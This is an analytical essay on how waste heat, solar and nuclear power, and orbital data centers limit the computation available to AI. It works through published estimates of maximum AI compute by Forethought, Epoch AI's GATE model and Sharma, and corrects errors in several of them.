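Heat may limit AI on Earth before the supply of energy does. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, because a calculation stores no energy. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not people use it, but burning coal or gas and using uranium or fusion fuel add extra heat.

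In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat people produce would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam quote his warning in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) and calculate the resulting warming with a simple model of the Earth's heat balance.

### From watts to degrees

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm object radiates from each square meter of its surface:

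**F = σT⁴**

T is the temperature in kelvin, which counts up from absolute zero in steps the size of a Celsius degree, and σ is a constant, 5.67×10^-8. The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m², the 340 W that arrives minus the 100 W it reflects, and radiates nearly the same amount. An object that radiates 240 W/m² has a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C, which is the temperature several kilometers up, where much of the escaping radiation starts. Greenhouse gases keep the surface at about 288 K, or 15 °C.

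If people add a heat flow Q, then F has to rise by Q. Because F grows with the fourth power of T, a 1 percent rise in F takes only a quarter of a percent rise in T:

**ΔT ≈ T × Q ÷ 4F**

One percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 W/m², or about 1,200 TW over the whole planet. Adding that much heat would raise the absolute temperature at which Earth radiates by about a quarter of a percent. Balbi and Lingam apply that percentage to the surface temperature, which gives a warming of 0.7 °C.

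That figure leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 W/m², and the usual central estimate is that this would eventually warm the surface by 3 °C. If the climate responds to direct heat in the same proportion, 2.4 W/m² would cause about 1.9 °C. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

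| Added heat | Per square meter | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.012 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 0.06 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 1,200 TW | 2.4 W | 0.7 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 6,000 TW | 12 W | 3.5 °C | about 10 °C |

The first row is roughly all the energy people use today. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) also arrives at 0.012 °C for the heat from present energy use. Balbi and Lingam compare the 0.04 W/m² with the 2.7 W/m² that human greenhouse gases trap, nearly 70 times as much. As long as people burn fossil fuels at close to today's rate, the carbon dioxide will cause far more warming than the heat. The last row applies the feedback ratio well beyond the conditions that scientists estimated it for, so it is only a rough guide.

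In 2009, Mark Flanner simulated the warming that heat from human energy use alone would cause in the continental United States and western Europe by 2100, when those regions would release about 1.2 W/m² of it. The simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.36 °C. The agreement may be partly luck, since the formula describes a whole planet and winds carry a region's heat elsewhere.

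Other estimates differ mostly in how much energy they assume. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2008 paper by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson for a warming of about 10 °C over 350 years, while *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) cites him for about 3 °C within a few hundred years. These figures are compatible because, if energy use grows 2 percent a year, warming reaches 10 °C only about 60 years after it reaches 3 °C. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, estimate 7 °C of warming at about 12,000 TW and 12 °C at 22,000 TW, again without feedbacks.

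### Where a tolerable limit might lie

The ceiling depends on how much warming people would accept, since no physical law sets it at 1,200 TW. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The lower is 6 °C of rapid warming, which ecological simulations suggest could be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Reaching it would take about 10,000 TW without climate feedbacks, or about 4,000 TW with them. The higher is a surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), at which water vapor could reach the upper atmosphere and escape to space, gradually drying out the planet.

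Both are disasters, and a government planning for a livable climate would stop far earlier. A limit of half a degree, on top of the warming greenhouse gases have caused, would allow only about 300 TW of added heat. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could allow more, as could reflecting more sunlight with pale surfaces or with particles in the upper atmosphere, though the particles would have side effects.

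The limit applies to all the heat a power plant releases, including the part that never becomes electricity. Under a limit of 1,200 TW, nuclear plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity could supply about 400 TW. At a PUE of 1.3 and 10^12 FLOP per joule, that would support 3×10^26 FLOP per second, about 14,000 times what AI hardware does now. The 1,700 TW that the GATE model allows for computing would exceed the limit if it came from fuel.

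### Why solar power adds less heat

Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns part of it into electricity, which a data center turns into heat elsewhere, so the planet's total heat hardly changes. But panels are dark, so they also absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back to space, and this adds new heat.

Balbi and Lingam write the extra heat as the difference between the planet's reflectivity (about 30 percent) and the panels', multiplied by the sunlight falling on the area the panels cover. If panels reflected nothing and turned all the light they absorbed into electricity, solar power would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound, and real panels fall well short of it. A farm that delivers 20 percent of its light as electricity has to darken five times as much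 ground as a perfect one. The table below assumes such panels, with a reflectivity of 10 percent:

| Source of one unit of electricity | Units of heat added to the Earth |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, 33 percent efficient | 3.0 |
| Gas plant, 55 percent efficient | 1.8 |
| Solar panels on pale sand that reflects 35 percent | 1.25 |
| Solar panels on scrub that reflects 20 percent | 0.5 |
| Solar panels on dark water that reflects 10 percent | about 0 |

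The solar figures are somewhat too high, because clouds and air would have stopped part of the reflected light from reaching space. The gas figure leaves out carbon dioxide.

Even this reduced heating matters at the scale of the top tier. The 900 TW of solar electricity estimated earlier requires panels that receive about 4,600 TW of sunlight. If the ground beneath them had reflected 25 percent of that sunlight, the panels would add about 700 TW of heat, or 1.4 W/m², and eventually warm the planet by around 1 °C. Nuclear plants supplying the same electricity would add 2,700 TW of heat and warm it by more than 4 °C. Better panels would add less heat, since a solar farm twice as efficient would cover half the ground.

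In the extreme case, perfectly black panels over the whole planet would absorb the 100 W/m² that the Earth now reflects. This would warm the planet by about 27 °C without feedbacks, according to the formula. Balbi and Lingam caution that real solar farms can warm or cool their surroundings in ways that a global average does not show.

### The "Kelvin limit"

Two groups calculated in 2026 how long energy use could grow before waste heat limited it. Nachtrieb and Smith found that 67 years of 15 percent annual growth would reach what they call the "Kelvin limit", where human energy use would heat Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water.

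The result follows only if the Earth starts at 255 K, but that is the temperature of the upper air, while the boiling point used is the one at the surface. Starting from 255 K gives a limit of about 430,000 TW, and starting from the surface's 288 K halves it. Correcting the mistake brings the date forward by only about five years, because energy use growing 15 percent a year doubles in less than five.

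The choice of boiling point as the limit matters much more. That limit, 430,000 TW, is two and a half times all the sunlight the Earth intercepts and some 360 times the 1,200 TW that would warm the planet by about 2 °C. Under the same assumptions, energy use would reach 1,200 TW in 27 years, so the 67-year estimate greatly overstates the time available.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will constrain AI in the coming decades more than data or money. They correctly distinguish solar power, which redirects energy already arriving from the Sun, from fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat. But they write that the Earth's capacity to radiate heat to space is near its maximum. There is no such maximum near today's temperatures, because the planet radiates more heat as it warms, by the Stefan–Boltzmann law.

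*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that the world would reach 1.5 °C of warming in 6.5 years if the Earth kept gaining heat at its current rate. Zhu and Zhu start from 0.3 °C of warming left before that threshold and estimate that the Earth absorbs 4.76×10^23 joules for each degree, so it can absorb another 1.42×10^23 joules. The planet now takes in 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, or 2.19×10^22 joules a year.

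The division is right, but the 1.36 W/m² is mostly energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, rather than waste heat. All human energy use, about 20 TW, releases 6×10^20 joules a year, or 3 percent of the total. AI uses an average of 28 GW and releases about 9×10^17 joules a year, which would bring the date forward by a few hours. Zhu and Zhu call AI's direct heat a minor factor at present.

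They nevertheless suggest that runaway growth in AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over the whole period, ten to twenty times humanity's total energy use, and nobody could build the power plants in that time.

The countdown also implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade, well above the recent pace of roughly a quarter of a degree. At the recent pace, the remaining 0.3 °C would take more than ten years. The 1.5 °C limit is a target that governments adopted in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The risk of irreversible damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so there is little reason to expect the ecological collapse that Zhu and Zhu predict at exactly that point.

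### Moving the computers off the planet

The Earth's size sets the limits on both sunlight and heat. The planet intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so collectors in space could in principle gather over two billion times as much power as the entire top tier.

Space-based solar power would use satellites to collect sunlight and beam it to receivers on the ground, usually as microwaves. Balbi and Lingam point out that energy brought to Earth from outside warms the planet further. A data center running on beamed power would add all of that power to the Earth's heat, although the losses in the solar cells would stay in space. Satellites that also carried the computers would send down only data.

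Computers in orbit still warm the Earth a little. Seen from 700 km up, the Earth fills more than a quarter of the sky, so roughly a quarter of the heat a satellite radiates goes toward it. Low orbits would therefore raise the limit that waste heat sets on computing power about fourfold, and much higher orbits would nearly remove it.

Rocket launches add some heat too, which Zhu and Zhu call a debt that a satellite has to work off. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket yet built, burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, releasing about 5×10^13 joules. If it carried 100 tonnes of satellites drawing 100 kW per tonne, they would release that much heat in orbit in two months. A satellite that works for several years therefore easily offsets the heat from its launch.

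### Cooling in a vacuum

Space is cold, but that does not make cooling easy. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from a computer. In a vacuum only radiation can, so a satellite needs large panels that glow in the infrared. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives their size. For panels that radiate from both faces at 90 percent of the ideal rate, ignoring the heat they receive from the Sun and the Earth:

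| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 750 W | 1.3 km² |
| 60 °C | 1,250 W | 0.8 km² |
| 100 °C | 1,980 W | 0.5 km² |

Hotter radiators can be smaller, but a radiator must be cooler than the chips for heat to flow to it. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that the saving in area holds only if the pipes that move the heat, the resistance to punctures and the weight per square meter all remain adequate at the higher temperature.

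Supplying 1 GW in orbit would take 2.9 km² of solar panels that convert 25 percent of the light, more than three times the area of radiators needed to shed that power as heat at 60 °C. These areas do not support the conclusion of Zhu and Zhu's sequel that radiation is too inefficient for orbital computing to reach a useful scale, though their first paper calls moving data centers off the planet the obvious long-term solution.

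*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes removing the separate radiators by mounting the chips across the back of the solar array, which would shed the heat. A panel in full sunlight has to radiate everything it absorbs, whether or not some of the energy passes through a chip first, so the chips do not change its average temperature. With 90 percent absorption and emission, that temperature is about 58 °C, which chips can tolerate. The hard part is spreading the heat evenly from each chip, which limits how large the panels can be. The proposed 16 MW satellite would fit in a single Starship and orbit along the line between day and night, where it could stay in sunlight almost all the time.

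### Mass and cost

*Orbital Data Centers* concludes that data-center satellites are technically feasible but would not automatically compete with data centers on the ground. Its cost figures imply that a satellite weighs about 40 kg for each kilowatt it delivers to its computers, while SpaceX assumes 10 kg.

Much of the economics depends on this difference in mass. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of computing weighs 40,000 tonnes. At $1,000 per kilogram, which is less than launch customers pay today, launching it would cost $40 billion. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $8 billion. If the mass were 10 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $10 billion and $2 billion at those prices. On the ground, five years of electricity for a 1 GW site costs about $9 billion even at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Orbit can therefore compete with the ground on energy costs only if launch prices fall severalfold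 or satellites become much lighter, and companies would still have to pay for the satellites. A company that faces years of waiting for a grid connection might accept a higher price.

Cheaper launches would not solve other problems with computing in orbit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists several that better operations cannot remove, including debris strikes on large exposed surfaces and limited bandwidth to the ground. Satellites that pass through the Earth's shadow also need batteries or must stop computing while they are in it. Maintenance in orbit could extend a satellite's life, but it would not shrink the radiators. These limits favor work that needs little communication with the ground for each unit of computing.

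### SpaceX's million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to launch up to one million data center satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," meaning one that can use all the power of its star. According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), the full constellation would generate 120 GW, or about one part in 3×10^15 of the Sun's output.

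But 120 GW is large compared with AI's present power use. A sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts about half of the satellites in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where they would spend roughly a third of the time in the Earth's shadow. If the 120 GW is peak output, the average would be about 100 GW, still more than three times what AI uses now. Warming the planet with 1,200 TW of heat released on the ground would take the power of 10,000 such constellations.

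How quickly computing can be added in orbit depends on Starship. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh* describes a scenario in which SpaceX launches a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kW per tonne, adding 100 GW of computing a year. At 100 tonnes per rocket, that would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

Amazon, its sister company Blue Origin and the satellite operator Viasat raised concerns about crowded orbits. SpaceX replied that the system would occupy 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this correctly by treating each ring of satellites as a tube 1 km across, but volume is a weak measure of collision risk because the rings cross each other and other satellites fly through them. Some rings in the sample layout hold more than 11,000 satellites, one every 4 km. SpaceX also promised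 to study how frequent launches and satellites burning up affect the upper atmosphere, and to deploy in phases so that it can adjust.

On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch one million orbital data centers. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half of the satellites by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The company had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines. The approval covers altitudes up to 1,002 km and satellites 70 to 75 m across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The agency deferred its decision on part of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). Starship was still making test flights that month.

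### Google's four chips

Google is testing the idea on a much smaller scale through a research effort called Project Suncatcher. On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carried the project's refrigerator-sized prototype satellite into orbit. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes the project as a moonshot.

The satellite, which Google built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, carries four tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips, of the same kind it uses in its data centers. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the mission will measure how the chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. Radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory and gradually damage its circuits, so the results will help show how long a satellite can keep working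 to earn back the cost of its launch.

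## How estimates of maximum AI compute use the tiers

Estimating the most computation AI could ever do requires choosing a distant power tier, the share of it that goes to AI, and a computing efficiency. Estimates from Forethought, Epoch AI and Sharma range from 10^28 to nearly 10^35 FLOP per second. They assume similar amounts of power, between 1,000 and 10,000 TW, so nearly all of the gap comes from different assumptions about efficiency.

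### A chain of multiples

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought ask how far AI could grow before physics stops it, leaving regulation aside. They count in effective compute, which treats better software as if it were more hardware. For power, they multiply a few rough figures from early 2025:

- Data centers used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and gave 10 to 20 percent of their capacity to AI, so AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent.
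- That share could grow 100 times, to between 10 and 30 percent.
- Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy capture by about 3,000.
- Collecting all the Sun's output in space could multiply it by another billion.

On Earth the product is 300,000, described as about five orders of magnitude but nearer five and a half. Space adds about nine more orders of magnitude. In watts, 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity is 3 to 10 GW, and 300,000 times that is 1,000 to 3,000 TW. The estimate for AI on Earth therefore amounts to around 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

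The 100-fold step applies to a share of electricity, so the steps are consistent only if the factor of 3,000 also multiplies electricity, giving a total of about 10,000 TW. If it multiplied energy of all kinds, as the wording suggests, the total would be 54,000 TW, and AI's 10 to 30 percent would be more than five times what the steps give.

AI's electricity use has also grown since then, which leaves less room for further growth. Its average draw of about 28 GW in 2026 is 0.8 percent of the world's electricity, so reaching 10 to 30 percent would now take a 12- to 36-fold increase. Some of the apparent growth is a correction, because the IEA's later figures imply that AI already used nearly 0.4 percent in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith start from 1.5 percent, but that is the share used by all data centers.

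Recomputing the chain from 28 GW gives a different answer for each solar ceiling:

| Total solar electricity | AI's part at 10 to 30 percent | Multiple of AI's 2026 draw | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 TW (farms on a third of the land) | 90 to 270 TW | 3,200 to 9,600 | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| 6,000 TW (panels on all land) | 600 to 1,800 TW | 21,000 to 64,000 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| 10,000 TW (3,000 times electricity) | 1,000 to 3,000 TW | 36,000 to 107,000 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
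| 54,000 TW (3,000 times all energy) | 5,400 to 16,200 TW | 190,000 to 580,000 | 5.3 to 5.8 |

"About five" is still a fair summary of the chain as it was probably intended. With solar farms that people could plausibly build, four is closer.

The step into space has a similar problem. The Sun puts out 3.8×10^26 watts, 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts, so a billionfold increase would be about right if panels on Earth already captured most of the sunlight arriving here. At 10,000 TW, they would capture only a small part of it. Collectors that converted 30 percent of the Sun's output would supply about 11 billion times that 10,000 TW, an increase of ten orders of magnitude.

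In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use these figures to estimate how far AI could advance if AI systems and robots did every step of producing it, from writing the software to building chip factories. They add five orders of magnitude for power on Earth to six for chip efficiency and twelve for software, for a total of 23. Using the Sun's entire output raises the total to 32. They count each thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump like that between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Power on Earth would then contribute nearly two jumps, and the whole Sun nearly five. Lowering the solar ceiling from 10,000 TW to 900 TW removes about a third of a jump. The software estimate is much less certain. It is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, which is wider than the entire contribution of power on Earth.

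### A cap based on heat

The economic model *GATE* caps the world's usable computation at 2×10^38 FLOP a year, about 300 million times what AI hardware does now. Epoch AI derived the cap from the heat that computers give off. It used the Stefan–Boltzmann law to estimate that the Earth, treated as a perfect radiator at 300 K, radiates roughly 5×10^24 joules a year. It assumed that computers could use 1 percent of this, an average of about 1,600 TW, and multiplied by 4×10^15 FLOP per joule, its rounded limit for present chip technology.

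The heat calculation contains a slip. Those inputs actually give about 7×10^24 joules a year, while the real Earth, which radiates like an object at 255 K, gives off 3.9×10^24. The published figure happens to lie close to the 5.5×10^24 joules of sunlight that the Earth intercepts each year. An error of this size hardly matters beside the range that Epoch AI gives for the cap:

| Version of the cap | Energy for computing per year | Average power | FLOP per joule | FLOP per year |
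|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5×10^20 J | 16 TW | 1.6×10^14 | 8×10^34 |
| Default | 5×10^22 J | 1,600 TW | 4×10^15 | 2×10^38 |
| High | 5×10^24 J | 160,000 TW | 10^17 | 5×10^41 |

The low version uses the world primary energy tier and counts every joule of fuel as electricity. The high version uses nearly all incoming sunlight, which no set of panels could capture. The two efficiencies are two standard deviations on either side of the CMOS estimate. The difference in energy changes the cap 10,000-fold and the difference in efficiency changes it about 600-fold, so the choice of tier accounts for most of the range.

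*GATE* also mixes number precisions. It starts from the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip, 10^15 FLOP per second, but its cap counts 4-bit operations. At 16 bits, the same energy would allow only about 1.5×10^37 FLOP a year, so the model overstates the gap between present hardware and the cap by roughly a factor of ten.

The cap takes effect gradually, through this formula:

**usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ cap)**

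Q is the computation that all installed hardware could do in a year. 9 percent of Q goes unused when Q is a tenth of the cap, and half goes unused when Q equals the cap. Beyond that point, further hardware adds less and less computation.

Whether such a cap would hold back AI depends on how much computation AI needs. By default, Epoch AI assumes that training a system that can do every job takes about 3×10^36 effective FLOP. With today's software, the world's computers could do that about 60 times a year at the default cap, but a single training run would occupy all of them for 37 years at the low cap. The default settings let software become 10,000 times more efficient, which would shorten the 37 years to less than two days, so even the low cap might not hold AI back.

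Running AI systems also takes computation. Epoch AI assumes that replacing one human worker in the hardest jobs takes about 10^24 FLOP a year. With no software gains, the default cap would support 200 trillion digital workers, and the low cap would support about 80 billion, or ten for each person alive.

### Counting in brains

Sharma also expresses computation in units of minds, using a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they control because he wanted to know which ones astronomers might detect from afar. A Type I civilization controls the energy of its planet, a Type II the full output of its star, and a Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4×10^37 watts.

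The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous index, with P as power in watts:

**K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10**

Humanity's power use of 20 TW gives K = 0.73. Each increase of 0.1 in K is a tenfold increase in power, so humanity uses only one five-hundredth of the power that Type I requires.

Sharma defines Type I as the energy that strikes the planet and puts it at about 10^16 watts, or 10,000 TW. The Earth actually intercepts 17 times that much, so Sharma's figure is a small fraction of the sunlight tier. It happens to equal the total that best fits Forethought's chain.

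The calculation multiplies power, the share used for computing, and efficiency, then divides by the speed of a human brain. Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule and 10^16 FLOP per second for a brain. All of today's primary energy would then support 2×10^25 FLOP per second, equivalent to two billion brains, and Type I power would support the equivalent of a trillion. A Type I civilization that used 1 percent of its power for computing would have the equivalent of ten billion brains, about one for each person.

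The brain figure is the least certain number here because researchers disagree about which events in a brain count as operations. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives around 10^15 FLOP per second. Including slower chemical changes and the processing inside each neuron's branches raises the estimate to 10^17. The choice between sustained and peak efficiency adds another factor of ten, so the full range spans a factor of a thousand. The AI hardware running in 2026 could therefore be equivalent to between 200,000 and 200 million brains. Sharma's central values give about two million.

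Sharma's paper is inconsistent about how many brain equivalents the Earth already supplies. In the discussion of uncertainty, Sharma writes that it supplies tens of millions, but the paper's calculation for 2024 gives 180,000 to 1.1 million using the central estimate for the brain and at most 11 million using the lowest.

The tier a goal requires can also depend on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Sharma calculates that at 10^13 FLOP per joule, a level the paper's slowest scenario reaches in 2035, one brain equivalent for each of ten billion people would take 10 TW, about half of the world's primary energy. Computers need electricity, however, and power plants could generate only about 8 TW from the entire primary supply. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, the goal takes 1 TW, less than a third of the electricity the world uses now. If it does 10^17, the goal takes 100 TW,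 which only solar power on a vast scale could supply.

Sharma concludes that energy does not currently limit machine thinking, because AI uses so little of the supply. The arithmetic supports this even if fuel is not counted as electricity, but only if other users would give up their power. Sharma acknowledges this condition by treating AI's share of the supply as a political choice.

### Compute at each tier

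The table assumes a PUE of 1.3 throughout and that all of each tier's power goes to AI. The two efficiencies are 10^12 FLOP per joule, today's sustained value, and 5×10^15 FLOP per joule, the estimated limit of present chip technology.

| Tier | Power | FLOP per second today | FLOP per second at the chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own use in 2026 | 0.028 TW | 2×10^22 | 1×10^26 |
| All data centers | 0.055 TW | 4×10^22 | 2×10^26 |
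| US grid | 0.5 TW | 4×10^23 | 2×10^27 |
| World electricity | 3.3 TW | 2.5×10^24 | 1.3×10^28 |
| World primary energy, turned into electricity | 8 TW | 6×10^24 | 3×10^28 |
| Solar farms on a third of the land | 900 TW | 7×10^26 | 3.5×10^30 |
| All incoming sunlight | 173,000 TW | 1.3×10^29 | 6.7×10^32 |

Expanding from the power used by today's data centers to solar farms on a third of Earth's land would multiply computation about 16,000 times. Replacing today's chips with the best that present technology might allow would multiply it 5,000 times without any new power plants. With those better chips, the US grid could support about three times as much computation as all those solar farms could with today's chips.

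The chip-limit column is the less reliable of the two. The limit assumes 4-bit arithmetic, while much of today's sustained work uses 8 or 16 bits. At 16 bits, Ho and colleagues' limit falls to 2.9×10^14 FLOP per joule and the 5,000-fold gain shrinks to about 300-fold. Their estimate also covers only the chip, and counting the power used by memory, networking and other equipment could cut the figures by a further half.

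The same arithmetic shows why the published estimates disagree:

| Estimate | Power for AI | FLOP per joule | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, all of Type I | 10,000 TW | 10^12 | 10^28 |
| *GATE*, default cap | 1,600 TW | 4×10^15 | 6×10^30 |
| Davidson and colleagues, on Earth | 1,000 to 3,000 TW | 3×10^19 | 3×10^34 to 9×10^34 |

Davidson and colleagues get the highest result, even though they may allow the least power, because they assume that engineers approach Landauer's limit. At the efficiency used in *GATE*, the power they allow would support 4×10^30 to 1.2×10^31 FLOP per second, almost the same as the *GATE* cap. Sharma's figure is low because the paper applies 2026 efficiency to a civilization that might exist centuries from now.

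### When chips are scarcer than power

FLOP per joule may be the wrong thing to measure while chips cost far more than the power they use. In 2023, Ho and colleagues compared the price of an H100, about $30,000, with the cost of powering it for five years, about $3,000 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the chip's efficiency would have saved the buyer $1,500, while halving its price would have saved $15,000. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts chips at 60 to 70 percent of the capital cost of a data center.

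Chipmakers can also improve chips in ways that FLOP per joule doesn't measure. Sharma reports that NVIDIA's Rubin chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with about one kilowatt for the earlier B200, so its rated efficiency is not clearly higher. But it can move data to and from memory nearly three times as fast, which speeds up real programs.

At today's prices, nobody could afford enough chips to use all the power in the upper tiers. Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster needed 1,700 watts per H100. At that rate, 900 TW would run about 530 billion H100s, which would cost about $16 quadrillion at the 2023 price, or more than a century of the world's economic output. Any estimate that uses the solar tier therefore assumes that chips become much cheaper.

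Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) infer in *Photons = Tokens* that a lack of installed hardware, not a lack of energy, held AI back in 2024. AI in the United States used about 65 TWh that year. They calculate that, at 0.0005 watt-hours per token (a piece of text three or four characters long), this was enough for 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world. They estimate that people actually used about 125 a day each.

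The comparison does not show that hardware is the limit, because AI systems had already used the 65 TWh, so the hardware to use it must have existed. The gap probably means that the average token took much more energy than they assumed, or that their count of tokens is far too low. They estimate that training used 30 to 40 percent of the electricity, but that explains only a little of the 350-fold gap. A writer in Scientific American argues instead that power infrastructure is the most immediate limit and that electrical equipment takes more than two years to arrive.

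FLOP per joule is the right measure for a ceiling, whether chips or power are scarcer now. A ceiling assumes a fixed number of watts, so the only way to get more arithmetic is to do more per joule. Davidson and colleagues chose the measure because they also count growth in chip production by the energy the chips use, which lets them multiply the two. If chips became cheaper but no more efficient, companies would buy more of them, which would raise power use without changing the total room for growth.

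The limit on chip efficiency would eventually also limit how far the price of computation can fall. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10^22 operations at 16 bits if chips reached Ho and colleagues' limit. An H100 running at full speed for five years does about 5×10^18 operations for each dollar of its cost. Computation could therefore become about 2,000 times cheaper before electricity alone accounted for the whole price. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses the same reasoning to limit how much computing a dollar of hardware can ever buy. Assuming electricity at one cent a kilowatt-hour and chips that last ten years, it gets 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, compared with 10^18 now.

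Counting tokens per joule rather than FLOP per joule makes the room for growth look far larger. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that one token takes about 1.8 joules, while the minimum for erasing the 12 bits they assign to it is 3.4×10^-20 joules. They therefore describe current hardware as 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The Landauer-based limit of Davidson and colleagues is only about 3×10^7 times today's sustained efficiency. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 10^12 operations a model performs to choose each token, which the token-based minimum leaves out. Better chips could not close that part of the gap, because closing it would require a model that did almost no arithmetic. The same figures also provide a check on the sustained efficiency used here, since 10^12 operations for 1.8 joules is about 6×10^11 FLOP per joule.

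## Which tier matters on which timescale

A ceiling limits AI only once AI's power use comes near it, and the date when that happens depends on growth as much as on the ceiling's size. If power use grows at a constant rate:

**years to a tier = ln(tier ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is continuous, so growth of 17 percent a year is ln(1.17), or 0.157, and doubling every year is ln(2), or 0.693. Data centers drew an average of 55 GW in 2025, and the world's customers used 60 times as much electricity. Since ln(60) is 4.09, data centers would match today's world electricity use in 26 years (4.09/0.157) if their use grew 17 percent a year, and in about six years (4.09/0.693) if it doubled every year.

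The table uses two growth rates. The first is 17 percent a year, which is how much data centers' electricity use rose in 2025. The second is one doubling a year, roughly the trend Ostrovsky reports for the power needed to train a leading model and for the data centers that do the training.

| Tier | Multiple of 55 GW | Doublings | Years at 17 percent a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
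| US grid, 0.5 TW | 9 | 3.2 | 14 | 3 |
| World electricity, 3.3 TW | 60 | 5.9 | 26 | 6 |
| World primary energy, 20 TW | 360 | 8.5 | 38 | 8.5 |
| Solar farms on a third of the land, 900 TW | 16,000 | 14 | 62 | 14 |
| Incoming sunlight, 173,000 TW | 3 million | 22 | 95 | 22 |

Because the formula takes a logarithm, the dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the tier. Making a tier ten times larger delays the date by about 15 years at 17 percent annual growth and by a little over three years at one doubling a year. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one makes the time to reach any tier more than four times as long.

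The table also treats each tier as fixed, though people keep adding to the lower ones. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the IEA expects the world's electricity use to nearly double by 2050, which works out to just under 3 percent growth a year. When a tier is growing, the formula should use the difference between its growth rate and that of data centers. Data centers growing 17 percent a year would then catch up with world electricity in 32 years instead of 26.

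### Why neither rate can simply continue

The 17 percent is an average of two very different rates. According to the IEA, electricity use in 2025 grew 50 percent at AI-focused data centers and about 6 percent at all others. If both rates held, AI's share of the total would rise each year, and combined growth would speed up to 20 percent in 2026 and 35 percent in 2030. Gartner forecasts a larger rise for 2026, 26 percent.

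Annual doubling has the opposite problem, because it describes the largest training runs, which started small. Epoch AI found that their power had grown 2.2-fold a year. A single run can grow that fast by taking a larger share of the machines that companies already own, but AI as a whole can grow only as fast as companies add machines. Epoch AI's white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute treats the years after 2030 as much less certain, because the upfront cost of one frontier model could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by then.

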